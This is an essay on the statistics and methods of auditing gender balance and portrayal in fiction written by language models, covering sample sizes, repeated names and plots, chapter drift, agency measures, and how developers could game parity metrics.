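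A matched set of human stories needs to be similar to the generated ones in subject, date and length. Russell and colleagues have a human story for every prompt, but they can't release these stories for copyright reasons. The human stories average about 6,400 words and DeepSeek's about 2,900, so a raw comparison would mix the effects of writer and length. Rohrbacher and colleagues cut each human book to the length of its generated counterpart. Their human books are out of copyright and easy to share, but a gender gap between a novel from 1890 and a story from 2026 could reflect the difference in date.

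### How many stories are enough

Suppose the female speech share has a standard deviation of 25 percentage points across a model's stories. This number is illustrative but plausible, because the lead's gender alone gives a standard deviation of 20 points in the earlier example, where women had 60% of the mentions in novels with a heroine and 20% in novels with a hero.

For n independent stories, the 95% margin of error of the average is

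margin = 1.96 × 0.25 / √n

The margin of error is 2 points either way with 600 stories, about 5 points with 100, and more than 15 points with 10.

These figures assume that each story has its own prompt, drawn at random from the prompts the audit is supposed to represent. Many audits instead use a few prompts and run each one repeatedly, and stories from the same prompt tend to be alike. The within-prompt correlation ρ is the proportion of the variation in speech share that comes from differences between prompts. For k prompts with m stories each, the effective sample size is

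n_eff = km / (1 + (m − 1)ρ)

With 50 prompts, 20 stories each and a correlation of 0.3 between stories from the same prompt, the sample size is divided by 1 + 19 × 0.3, or 6.7. The 1,000 stories therefore carry as much information as about 149 independent ones. The margin of error is 4 points, compared with 1.5 if all 1,000 were independent.

Running the same prompts more times barely helps, because as m grows, the effective sample size approaches k / ρ, which is 50 / 0.3, or about 167. Even a million stories from these 50 prompts would leave a margin of about 3.8 points. The table shows how many prompts and stories it takes to match 600 independent stories at the same correlation.

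| Runs per prompt | Prompts needed | Stories needed |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 600 | 600 |
| 2 | 390 | 780 |
| 5 | 264 | 1,320 |
| 20 | 201 | 4,020 |

Each 100,000-word story cost $1.32 to produce with Wan and Chen's system using the cheaper model. At that rate, the first row would cost about $800 and the last about $5,300. New prompts are therefore a better use of money than new runs, unless good prompts are very hard to write.

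Repeating some prompts is still useful, because a single story can't show whether the model would make the captain male almost every time or only half the time. The repeats also provide an estimate of ρ, which no audit has published for speech share. For one model, an auditor might run 600 prompts once and 100 of them four more times, totaling 1,000 stories. If the 600 prompts cover six genres equally, the first runs give a margin of about 2 points overall and 5 points within each genre. Each prompt should count once in the overall average, however many runs it has.

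The calculation changes if the auditor cares only about the prompts in the test. For example, a company might want to know what its story app writes for the 50 prompt buttons on its home screen. Differences between the buttons are then part of what the auditor is measuring and no longer a source of error, so 20 runs of each would give a margin of about 1.3 points, though the result would not extend to any other prompt.

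Software can calculate the margin without a formula by resampling whole prompts. It draws prompts at random with replacement, keeps all the stories from each, recalculates the share, and repeats this thousands of times. The spread of the results measures the uncertainty. Resampling individual stories would treat 20 versions of the same lighthouse story as 20 separate pieces of evidence. Russell and colleagues resampled by prompt when they compared their classifiers.

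### Repeated names and plots

How much a new run adds depends on how varied the model's stories are. Mozo Quesada, Gálvez Rojas and López Valverde (2026), in *Character-Name Concentration in LLM Fiction*, tested this with names, using 44,782 stories from 20 models in four languages. They calculated the probability that two characters picked at random from a set of stories have the same first name:

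P(same name) = Σ c_i(c_i − 1) / (N(N − 1))

Here c_i is the number of characters with name i, and N is the total number of named characters. With ordinary prompts, the average probability was 7.3%. A writer who picked every name uniformly at random from 14 names would repeat names about as often.

Giving the models a list of names to avoid did not solve the problem, because they overused other names instead. The share of names found in civil registries also fell by more than half, which could make a gender audit harder because an invented name gives software less evidence of gender. A different method cut the probability to 0.4%. The model wrote each story with placeholders for the names and then proposed several sets of names, and software favoured sets whose names it had seen less often. However, the plots could remain just as similar, and so could the gender balance if the pronouns were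 written before the names were added.

*AI as a Tool for Simulation-Based Experiments in Literary Studies* (Wilkens, 2026) also describes a 2025 study in which plot elements recurred across a model's stories, while human plots were rarely duplicated. Russell and colleagues found that 79% of model-written stories had no subplots, compared with 57% of human ones. If stories without subplots have smaller casts, their gender shares will depend more on the lead and vary more from story to story, so an audit will need more stories.

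One likely cause is training on human preferences. Mozo Quesada and colleagues cite evidence that people who rate a model's answers prefer familiar text, so training on their ratings pushes the model towards typical answers. The OLMo 3 data loosely fit this explanation. Hamilton and Mimno's 11 words appear in 3.0% of the stories used for supervised fine-tuning, 8.0% of those in the preference data and 10.9% of those in the final reinforcement-learning stage. They suspect that training also steers models away from copyrighted characters and adult content, which would leave fewer safe stories to tell, but they did not test this.

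The degree of similarity varies between experiments. Wilkens gave models invented author biographies and had them write fiction chapter by chapter, and the results were less alike than a set of human novels. This doesn't directly contradict the other findings, because Wilkens compared numerical representations of whole texts, not names or plots. But it suggests that some of the similarity comes from repeating the same bare request, which is another reason to vary the prompts.

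Using several models doesn't remove the problem either. In Russell and colleagues' data, the average distance between human stories and a model's stories was 1.6 times the average distance between two models' stories. Developers may use similar training data and methods, so if five models all make most of their captains men, that is weaker evidence about the next model than five unrelated results would be.

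### Averaging stories of different lengths

Suppose one story has 10,000 words of dialogue, 20% of them spoken by women, and another has 1,000 words, 80% of them spoken by women. If we pool the words, women speak 2,800 of 11,000, or 25%. Averaging the two stories' shares gives 50%.

The pooled figure is the chance that a randomly chosen word of dialogue belongs to a woman, so it suits a question about all the dialogue in both stories combined. The average across stories describes a typical story, so it suits a question about how much of the dialogue the model gives women each time it writes one. The two figures differ whenever the female share is related to story length.

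Pooling also reduces the effective sample size, because long stories dominate. With weights w_i equal to the number of words in each story, a common approximation is

n_eff = (Σ w_i)² / Σ w_i²

For the two stories above, this is about 1.2, so the shorter story adds very little. Averaging the shares instead gives too much weight to stories with little dialogue. A story with a single line of dialogue gets a share of 0% or 100% and counts as much as a novel full of conversation. The auditor can set a minimum amount of dialogue in advance and report how many stories fall below it.

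When an audit combines models, pooling all the text gives more weight to models that write longer stories. Claude Sonnet 4.6's stories in Russell and colleagues' collection average 6,817 words and DeepSeek V3.2's average 2,946, so Claude would get more than twice DeepSeek's weight. To compare models, I would first average the stories within each model, then give the pooled figure alongside those averages.

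### Do short tests predict long stories?

Most gender audits of model-written stories use very short texts because they are easy to generate and label. The talking-animal stories had up to three added sentences, and the bedtime stories that Muthukumarana and colleagues requested had 100 to 200 words. The occupation audit used only story openings. Finkley and colleagues note that short stories are a common test case even in bias research that isn't specifically about fiction.

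Lum, Anthis and colleagues (2024), in *Bias in Language Models*, asked whether simple bias tests predict what models do in more realistic tasks. In one simple test, the model identifies which of two people a pronoun refers to. Another compares the probabilities of male and female words after a phrase such as "accountant is". The realistic tasks were to write a bedtime story about a child who grows up to have a given job, a short profile of a worker, and a paragraph for people learning English. Every task used 40 occupations and the same three measures of bias, including the average gap between the male and female proportions.

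Among the three Llama 2 models, the middle-sized one was the least biased on every simple measure. On the realistic tasks, it was the least biased in only two of nine comparisons, fewer than the three expected by chance. The realistic tasks also didn't agree well with one another. The version of the study published in 2025 reports no significant correlation between the standard measures and those from longer outputs.

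This is a good reason not to rely on simple tests, but it doesn't prove that their results are unrelated to results on longer texts. The 2024 version covers seven models from two families, both now old. With seven models, a correlation must exceed about 0.75 to be statistically significant, so the study could easily miss a moderate one. The bedtime stories were also limited to 1,000 tokens, so even the longest texts were far shorter than most novel chapters.

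Research on anti-Muslim bias supports the same conclusion. *MIRAGE* (2026) tested six models in several formats. Scores for the same prompts correlated at 0.61 between direct answers and answers after step-by-step reasoning, but at only 0.34 between direct answers and decisions the models made as agents. Changing the format changed which prompts produced bias.

Gender shares can also change with length because longer stories have larger supporting casts. Suppose a model makes 70% of its main characters women but only a third of its supporting characters. If each story has only a main character, the female share is 70%. In novels with a main character and 11 supporting characters, it falls to (0.7 + 11 / 3) / 12, or about 36%, even though the rates for main and supporting characters are the same.

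No published audit appears to have measured text share or speech share in multi-chapter fiction written by a language model. The count of gendered words in children's stories comes closest to a text share, but those stories are simple and short. The four-chapter stories are long enough and already public, so someone could fill part of this gap by measuring them, without generating new stories.

### Testing for drift between chapters

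The balance of men and women can also change over a long story. A novel might open with a heroine and gradually fill up with male officers, villains and witnesses. A sample of first chapters would then overstate women's share of the book.

To test for drift, the auditor calculates the female share separately for each chapter and fits a line through the results:

share_ij = a + b × j + u_i + e_ij

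Here j is the chapter number and b is the average change per chapter. The term u_i gives each story i its own overall level, so a novel about nuns doesn't distort the trend, and e_ij is the remaining variation. If b is −0.5 percentage points, a 40-chapter novel that starts at 50% will end at about 30%. Estimating one slope is also safer than comparing every pair of chapters, since some of the 780 pairs would differ by chance.

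Comparing early and late chapters of the same stories takes fewer stories than comparing separate sets. Suppose the share in each half of a novel has a standard deviation of 25 points, and the two halves correlate at 0.6. With 200 novels, the margin of error for the average change is about 3 points. If the auditor took first halves from 200 novels and second halves from 200 others, the margin would be about 5 points.

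Rohrbacher and colleagues used a model of this kind to study setting. They divided each story into ten equal sections, gave each story its own level, and found that the gap between language models and human writers was stable throughout. They also divided each chapter into quarters, because each chapter had its own prompt and might begin like a new story, with its own scene-setting and introductions. This matters for gender too, because if a language model reintroduces its heroine at the start of every chapter and then shifts to other characters, the female share will rise and fall within each chapter without any trend across the book.

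Measurement errors can also look like drift. Wan and Chen used a model to search their stories for contradictions. For an early version of their system, the number of reported contradictions per 10,000 words fell by about 40% between stories of 20,000 and 50,000 words, and again between 50,000 and 100,000, apparently because the judging model missed more of them in longer texts. Wan and Chen solved this by counting only contradictions that surface in roughly the last 10,000 words, while letting the judge use all the earlier text as evidence. An auditor who uses a model to label characters should likewise work through the book in sections of equal size, and check the error rate in early and late sections by hand.

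If the share drifts, the auditor can find out which characters cause it by dividing each chapter's text between characters who appear in chapter 1 and those who arrive later. The share might fall because most of the newcomers are men, even if the heroine keeps her share of the text, or because the heroine gradually gets less of the text while the cast stays the same. Both could produce the same slope, but a developer could address only the first by changing how the outline introduces new characters. The human novels in the comparison set need the same test because their casts also grow, and a decline that appears equally in both sets would not be specific to the model.

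## What equal shares leave unmeasured about portrayal

An audit can follow every rule described so far and still miss an unequal portrayal that a reader would notice straight away. Suppose a generated novel gives Anna and Ben half the text and half the dialogue each, so the female mention share and speech share are both 50%. Ben sails into a storm, finds Anna on a sinking boat and brings her home. Anna's half of the text is about her wet hair, her fear and her gratitude, and most of her lines are questions that let Ben explain what he is doing. The main objection to counting is that such figures make a story look fair even if its only woman is passive, decorative or dependent on a man.

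The shares are still useful, although the objection is right about what they measure. Software can calculate them for thousands of novels at little cost. Anyone can check them, because two readers of the same page will nearly always agree on whether the captain is "she", though they may well disagree about whether she is a complex character. Using the same written rules also makes the figures comparable across models and years.

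A large gap in presence matters whatever the characters do. Only 2% of the talking animals in Finkley and colleagues' stories were female, so portraying those few better could not have given children many female animals to read about. Better portrayal would also have been hard to measure, because a comparison of female and male bears would depend on just eight females.

### More women, described differently

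There is good evidence that women can appear at least as often as men and still be portrayed differently. *More of the Same* (Mickel, De-Arteaga and colleagues, 2025) found, as Chen and colleagues did, that models wrote about more women than men when the prompt named only an occupation. The researchers asked GPT-3.5, GPT-4o mini and Llama 3.1 for short biographies and character sketches of people in 63 occupations. On average women outnumbered men, even in many occupations where most real workers are men, though not among plumbers or carpenters.

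The researchers then looked, within each occupation, for words that were significantly more common in texts about one gender. Words about empathy, care and appearance were mostly typical of women. Sports words also followed gender stereotypes, but family words were more typical of men, contrary to the stereotype. The researchers requested a second set of texts that specified a woman or a man, and the words typical of each gender were similar to those in the first set, where the prompts hadn't specified a gender. A significance test doesn't measure how large these differences are or whether a reader would notice them.

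If a model keeps describing women the same way, adding women also adds stereotyped descriptions. Suppose a fifth of its biographies of women dwell on their looks. If the number of women rises from 30 to 70 in every 100 biographies, the number that dwell on women's looks rises from 6 to 14. Mickel and colleagues therefore warn against increasing the number of women without checking how the model describes them, but they also count women's absence as a harm in itself.

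Children's stories have a similar gap. In *Biased Tales*, Rooein, Zouhar and colleagues (2025) found 55.26% more details about the main character's appearance when that character was a girl instead of a boy. A collection with equal numbers of heroines and heroes would pass any parity test for main characters and still have this difference. The percentage is relative, so its importance depends on how common such details are. If a boy's story has two on average, a girl's has about three.

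We learn little about plot from either result. Raffini, Macori and colleagues (2025), in *A Close Reading Approach to Gender Narrative Biases in AI-Generated Stories*, read 15 stories of about 500 words, five each from ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude. They prompted the models to include five roles adapted from Vladimir Propp's analysis of folktales. These include the desired character, whom the main character wants to win or find, and the dispatcher, who sends the main character on the quest.

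| Role | Female | Male |
|---|---|---|
| Main character | 73% | 27% |
| Villain | 0% | 100% |
| Helper | 33% | 67% |
| Desired character | 47% | 47% |
| Dispatcher | 38% | 62% |
| All characters | 38% | 61% |

In one story the desired "character" was an object, so two rows don't add up to 100%. All ten main characters from Gemini and Claude were women, compared with one of ChatGPT's five.

Stories with a heroine often kept the old plot. One of Gemini's heroines flees from the villain until a man saves her. Another, a ship's captain, tries to save a man but fails, and everyone dies. In Claude's stories, a man usually steps in to protect the heroine once the conflict becomes physical. Raffini and colleagues conclude that changing the characters' gender isn't enough to remove this kind of bias.

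Their reading also found a ChatGPT story in which a man frees a woman, who later tells him, "You didn't save me. You only broke the cage." A coder counting rescues would record a man rescuing a woman, and the count would not show that the story questions whether he did.

Fifteen stories from one prompt are a small sample. Even if the stories were independent, a model that makes almost one villain in five a woman could still produce 15 male villains out of 15. The prompt may also have encouraged the traditional plot, because Propp's hero is male and the person he wins is a princess. The study is better evidence that a story can have both a heroine and a traditional rescue than of how often this happens.

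A larger experiment supports part of the same conclusion. Xu and Wang (2025), in *From Individuals to Interactions*, gave six models 1,440 prompts, each a text with a picture, for stories about one woman and one man. Other models judged which character led the story and whether each character had both good and bad traits. The published correlations imply that the woman led about 63% or 73% of GPT-4o's stories with a clear lead, depending on the judging model. The men were slightly more likely to have both good and bad traits.

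Xu and Wang call this pattern "surface-level elevation", meaning that women get the leading roles but less depth. The evidence that women get the leading roles is much stronger than the evidence that they get less depth. For GPT-4o, the correlation between being male and having mixed traits was only 0.02 with one judge and 0.07 with the other, where 1 is a perfect correlation. The judges' choice of lead matched the majority of four human readers in only about 69% of the stories checked.

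### Bedtime stories for daughters and sons

Muthukumarana and colleagues analysed 62,873 bedtime stories from 16 models. Their prompts came in matching versions for daughters and sons, which allows a more controlled comparison. They used software to count words from published dictionaries of agency (pursuing goals and getting things done) and communion (warmth and connection with other people).

Because the stories vary in length, the first step is to calculate a rate for each group:

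rate = 1,000 × matching words / all words

The log-rate ratio then compares the two groups:

G = ln(rate in stories for sons / rate in stories for daughters)

A value of zero means equal rates, and a positive value means the words are more common in stories for sons. The logarithm is symmetric for increases and decreases, so G is 0.69 if the rate for sons is double the rate for daughters and −0.69 if it is half. The formula 100 × (e^G − 1) converts G into a percentage change.

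Agency words appeared 34.88 times per 1,000 words in stories for sons and 32.14 times in stories for daughters. G is 0.082, which means the rate was 8.5% higher for sons. Communion words appeared 46.00 times per 1,000 words for sons and 49.33 times for daughters. G is −0.069, which means the rate was 6.7% lower for sons. These values of G come from a statistical model that compares stories with the same language model, country and narrator, but the raw rates give almost the same results.

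Subtracting one G from the other gives 0.082 − (−0.069) = 0.151, which means the ratio of agency words to communion words is 16.3% higher in stories for sons. This combined figure doesn't show which kind of language changed. GPT-4.1 used almost the same amount of agency language for both children but less communion language for sons. Gemma 3 12B used more agency language for sons but almost the same amount of communion language for both.

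A 150-word story for a son has on average 0.4 more agency words and 0.5 fewer communion words than one for a daughter, a difference too small for a parent to notice in a single story. But the pattern is consistent. When the models are combined, it appears for all 12 kinds of narrator and all 35 countries. The balance between agency and communion words also leans the same way in each of the 15 models with enough usable stories, though in one of them this could be due to chance.

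The harder problem is whether these words measure what readers perceive. Three reviewers compared the two stories in each of 50 matched pairs, judging which had more agency, communion and three other qualities. They agreed well with one another. On the four qualities with enough data, their scores on Krippendorff's alpha, a measure that corrects for chance agreement much as kappa does, were between 0.76 and 0.80. They agreed much less with the word counts:

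| Quality | Correlation between reviewers and word counts |
|---|---|
| Communion | 0.67 |
| Agency | 0.25 |
| Family emphasis | 0.12 |
| Ability | 0.04 |

Only the correlation for communion was clearly above zero. With 50 pairs, the true correlation for agency could be moderate or close to zero. The 8.5% figure is therefore good evidence of a difference in vocabulary but weak evidence that characters in stories for sons seem more active. Replacing the dictionaries with a language model didn't solve the problem, because GPT Astra-6's judgments of the same pairs had low agreement with the reviewers' on these qualities (kappas between 0.18 and 0.36).

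The word counts also cover every character in a story, and a story for a daughter may not have a heroine. To learn how models portray women and girls, an auditor would have to link each word to the character it describes, as description share already does, and then sort those words by meaning.

### Who acts on whom

Researchers can measure agency from grammar, without a dictionary of agency words. In "Ben pulled Anna from the water", Ben acts and Anna receives the action. Stuhler (2024), in *The gender agency gap in fiction writing (1850 to 2010)*, applied this idea to 87,531 works of fiction. Software found the clauses in which one character does something to another, and BookNLP identified the characters and their genders. The method counts Ben as the one who acts even in a passive clause such as "Anna was rescued by Ben".

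For each pair of a woman and a man with at least five such actions between them, Stuhler calculated

male surplus = 100 × (his actions towards her − her actions towards him) / all actions between them

The score runs from −100, when only the female character acts, to 100, when only the male character does. In Virginia Woolf's *The Years*, Eleanor performs 80% of the actions between her and her brother Martin, so their score is −60.

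Across the collection, men performed 53.6% of the actions between women and men, and women performed 46.4%. The difference of 7.2 percentage points is the gender agency gap. The gap nearly halved over the period, reaching about five points around 1990, but never closed. It was larger in books by men and almost absent in books by authors whom recommendation lists identify as feminist.

The kind of action matters too. In the mid-nineteenth century, men led in physical actions by as much as 19 points. Most gaps then narrowed, but villainous actions such as killing and harming skewed toward men almost as much around 2000 as they had 150 years earlier.

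Men could be more active towards women just because men have bigger parts. Stuhler tested this by estimating the gap for pairs in which the woman and the man are equally important in the book's network of characters. Differences in importance accounted for only 18.7% of the gap. If the same were true of generated novels, giving women larger parts would do little to make them more active towards men.

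The same data also support the case for counting. In an average book, 38.9% of actions were between men, 11.4% were between women, and the rest were between a woman and a man. Since every action involves two characters, women filled only about 36% of the places, 14 points short of half. Their share of the actions between women and men was less than four points short of half. The two figures aren't on quite the same scale, but in these books women's scarcity was at least as striking as their passivity.

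*BIASEDTALES-ML* (2026) cites an early study of generated fiction, from 2021, in which GPT-3 linked female characters more often with domestic settings and passive roles. A newer result from Xu and Wang is less clear. They counted how often each of their two characters was the subject of a sentence, and the average difference was less than one sentence per story in all six models. Their measure is cruder than Stuhler's because it counts "Anna waited" the same as "Anna rescued Ben".

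Stuhler's method should work on generated novels, which are long enough for many pairs to reach five actions. However, it counts "Anna begged Ben" as an action by Anna, although she is asking for help, and it leaves out "Anna escaped" because the verb has no object. *The GPT-WritingPrompts Dataset* (2024) describes one remedy for the first problem, a word list that scores how much power and agency each verb gives its subject and object. Stuhler tried weighting the verbs by agency and got very similar results, so the simple count may be adequate for large collections.

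### Who solves the problem, and how complex they are

A character can perform few actions and still decide how the story ends, so an audit of agency also needs to look at plot roles. A study of age, *Despite her age, Margaret was eager to make a change* (Sojib, Hossain and colleagues, 2026), offers a useful method. It collected 594 stories about everyday life from three models and used Claude Opus 5.5 to record whether the protagonist, someone else or both equally solved the central problem, and whether the protagonist got substantial help from someone younger, older or about the same age. Claude was not told which model had written a story or which age the prompt had requested.

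Older protagonists often received help from younger people, who sometimes made decisions for them. Many of the stories were warm in tone, and some treated an older person's success as surprising. A test for hostile language or a count of protagonists by age would miss these patterns.

An auditor can make a simple comparison by replacing age with gender. Suppose a model writes 100 novels with a heroine and 100 with a hero, and someone other than the protagonist solves the central problem in 40 of the heroines' novels and 15 of the heroes'. Half of the protagonists are women, but the heroines are more than twice as likely to depend on someone else. The auditor should also record the gender of whoever solves the problem, because a heroine rescued by her sister is a different case from one rescued by her husband.

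Antagonists need a separate count because a model's stories could reach parity overall even if every villain were a man, as every villain was in the 15 stories that Raffini and colleagues read. Bamman and colleagues found that language models can already identify major protagonists and antagonists fairly well from plot summaries of animated films.

Complexity is harder to measure. Brei, Sharma and colleagues (2026), in *CASPER in the Machine*, built a classifier that uses a language model to choose between eight pairs of labels for a story's protagonist:

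- stylised or natural
- coherent or incoherent
- whole or fragmentary
- literal or symbolic
- complex or simple
- transparent or opaque
- dynamic or static
- closed or open, meaning whether the story settles the character's fate

In a comparison of 200 human stories from Reddit with 4,400 stories from eight models, the models' protagonists were more likely to be stylised, to change during the story and to reach a clear resolution.

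Brei and colleagues did not study gender, but an auditor could run CASPER separately on female and male protagonists. Almost all the protagonists in the study, human-written or not, were coherent, whole and transparent, so those labels could show little difference between genders. The "complex or simple" label is more relevant to the objection that women in a story may be decorative.

The labels are also uncertain. Experts who labelled a separate test set of 100 stories, half of them human-written, reached a kappa of only 0.56, which is moderate agreement, and the classifier does worse than people. Errors of this kind tend to hide differences. If the classifier gives the wrong one of two labels at a rate e, whatever the character's gender, then

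measured gap = (1 − 2e) × true gap

With an error rate of 20%, a true gap of 20 percentage points between women and men would appear as 12. The formula fails if the classifier's errors differ by gender, for example if it labels the same hesitation as complexity in a hero and weakness in a heroine. Swapping the gendered words in a sample of stories and running the classifier again would expose this bias. CASPER has been tested only on protagonists in short stories, so it would need new checks before use on the supporting cast of a novel.

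### Meeting a target without changing the plot

A share becomes easier to manipulate once someone has a reason to reach a particular number. A developer might promise that women will speak half the dialogue in its model's stories, or an author using AI might need to meet a publisher's rule. Xu and Wang warn that developers could optimise future models for their test without dealing with the causes of unfairness.

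Suppose a generated story has three characters. Ben is the hero, Tom is the villain, and Anna is the woman Ben rescues. The table shows what happens if the developer raises women's share of the dialogue to 50% in three different ways:

- **Switching pronouns.** Tom becomes Tess, and nothing else changes.
- **Adding minor characters.** Ten women each get four mentions and two short lines, but have no effect on the plot.
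- **Lengthening speeches.** Anna says the same number of things as before, with 400 extra words about the weather.

| Measure | Original | Switched pronouns | Minor characters | Longer speeches |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Female speech share, by words | 30% | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| Female speech share, by turns | 30% | 50% | 50% | 30% |
| Female mention share | 30% | 50% | 50% | 30% |
| Female share of characters | 33% | 67% | 85% | 33% |
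| Women's share of actions between women and men | 25% | 36% | 25% | 25% |
| Who solves the problem | Ben | Ben | Ben | Ben |

The longer speeches are the easiest to detect because they raise women's share of the words to 50% but leave their share of the turns at 30%. The share of mentions also stays the same, since the extra words are about the weather.

With the minor characters added, both versions of speech share and the mention share reach 50%, so none of these measures would raise suspicion. The head count would, because 11 of the 13 characters are now women. The mention share for only the three most prominent characters is also a good check, since it stays at 30%. The Bechdel test would mislead further, since the story could pass it by having two of the new women discuss the tide.

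Switching pronouns is the hardest to judge. In the original, Anna performs 5 of the 20 actions between her and the two men, or 25%. When Tom, the villain, becomes Tess, actions between the villain and Anna no longer count as actions between women and men, but actions between the villain and Ben do. Women now perform 8 of the 22 actions between women and men, or 36%, although the plot is the same. Anna's share of the actions between her and the other two is still 25%, so the auditor needs figures for individual characters as well as for each gender.

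This switch may be legitimate. Film producers do much the same when they cast a woman in a part written for a man, and readers of the new version do meet a female villain. If most of a model's villains are men, that could be an improvement. But it doesn't improve Anna's portrayal, and the last row of the table shows that a man still solves the problem.

Developers can manipulate the additional measures too. Stuhler's method counts communication as action, so adding "Anna told Ben" ten times would raise women's share of the actions from 25% to 50%. Counting only physical actions would undo this increase. If the audit records who solves the problem, the model could have Anna pull the lever that saves the ship after Ben tells her which lever to pull. A coder would credit Anna, unless the coder also had to record who made the decision. If the model started describing Anna's looks in every scene,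 the female mention share would rise and the table's other measures would stay the same. Detecting this requires a separate count of appearance words.

Telling a model to be fair has had little effect so far. Xu and Wang instructed their six models to write balanced stories. According to one of the judging models, the gap in who led the story narrowed for five models and the gap in who was the subject of more sentences widened for four, but nearly all of these changes were small. A developer under pressure to reach 50% may therefore find it easier to change the numbers without changing the stories much.

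An auditor can make this harder by keeping some measures private until the developer has submitted the model and choosing new prompts for each audit. Running the same prompts on the previous version of the model also helps, because a sudden rise in speech share without any change in turns, actions or plot roles would be suspicious. People should then read a random sample of the stories in full, particularly those scoring close to 50% on every measure.
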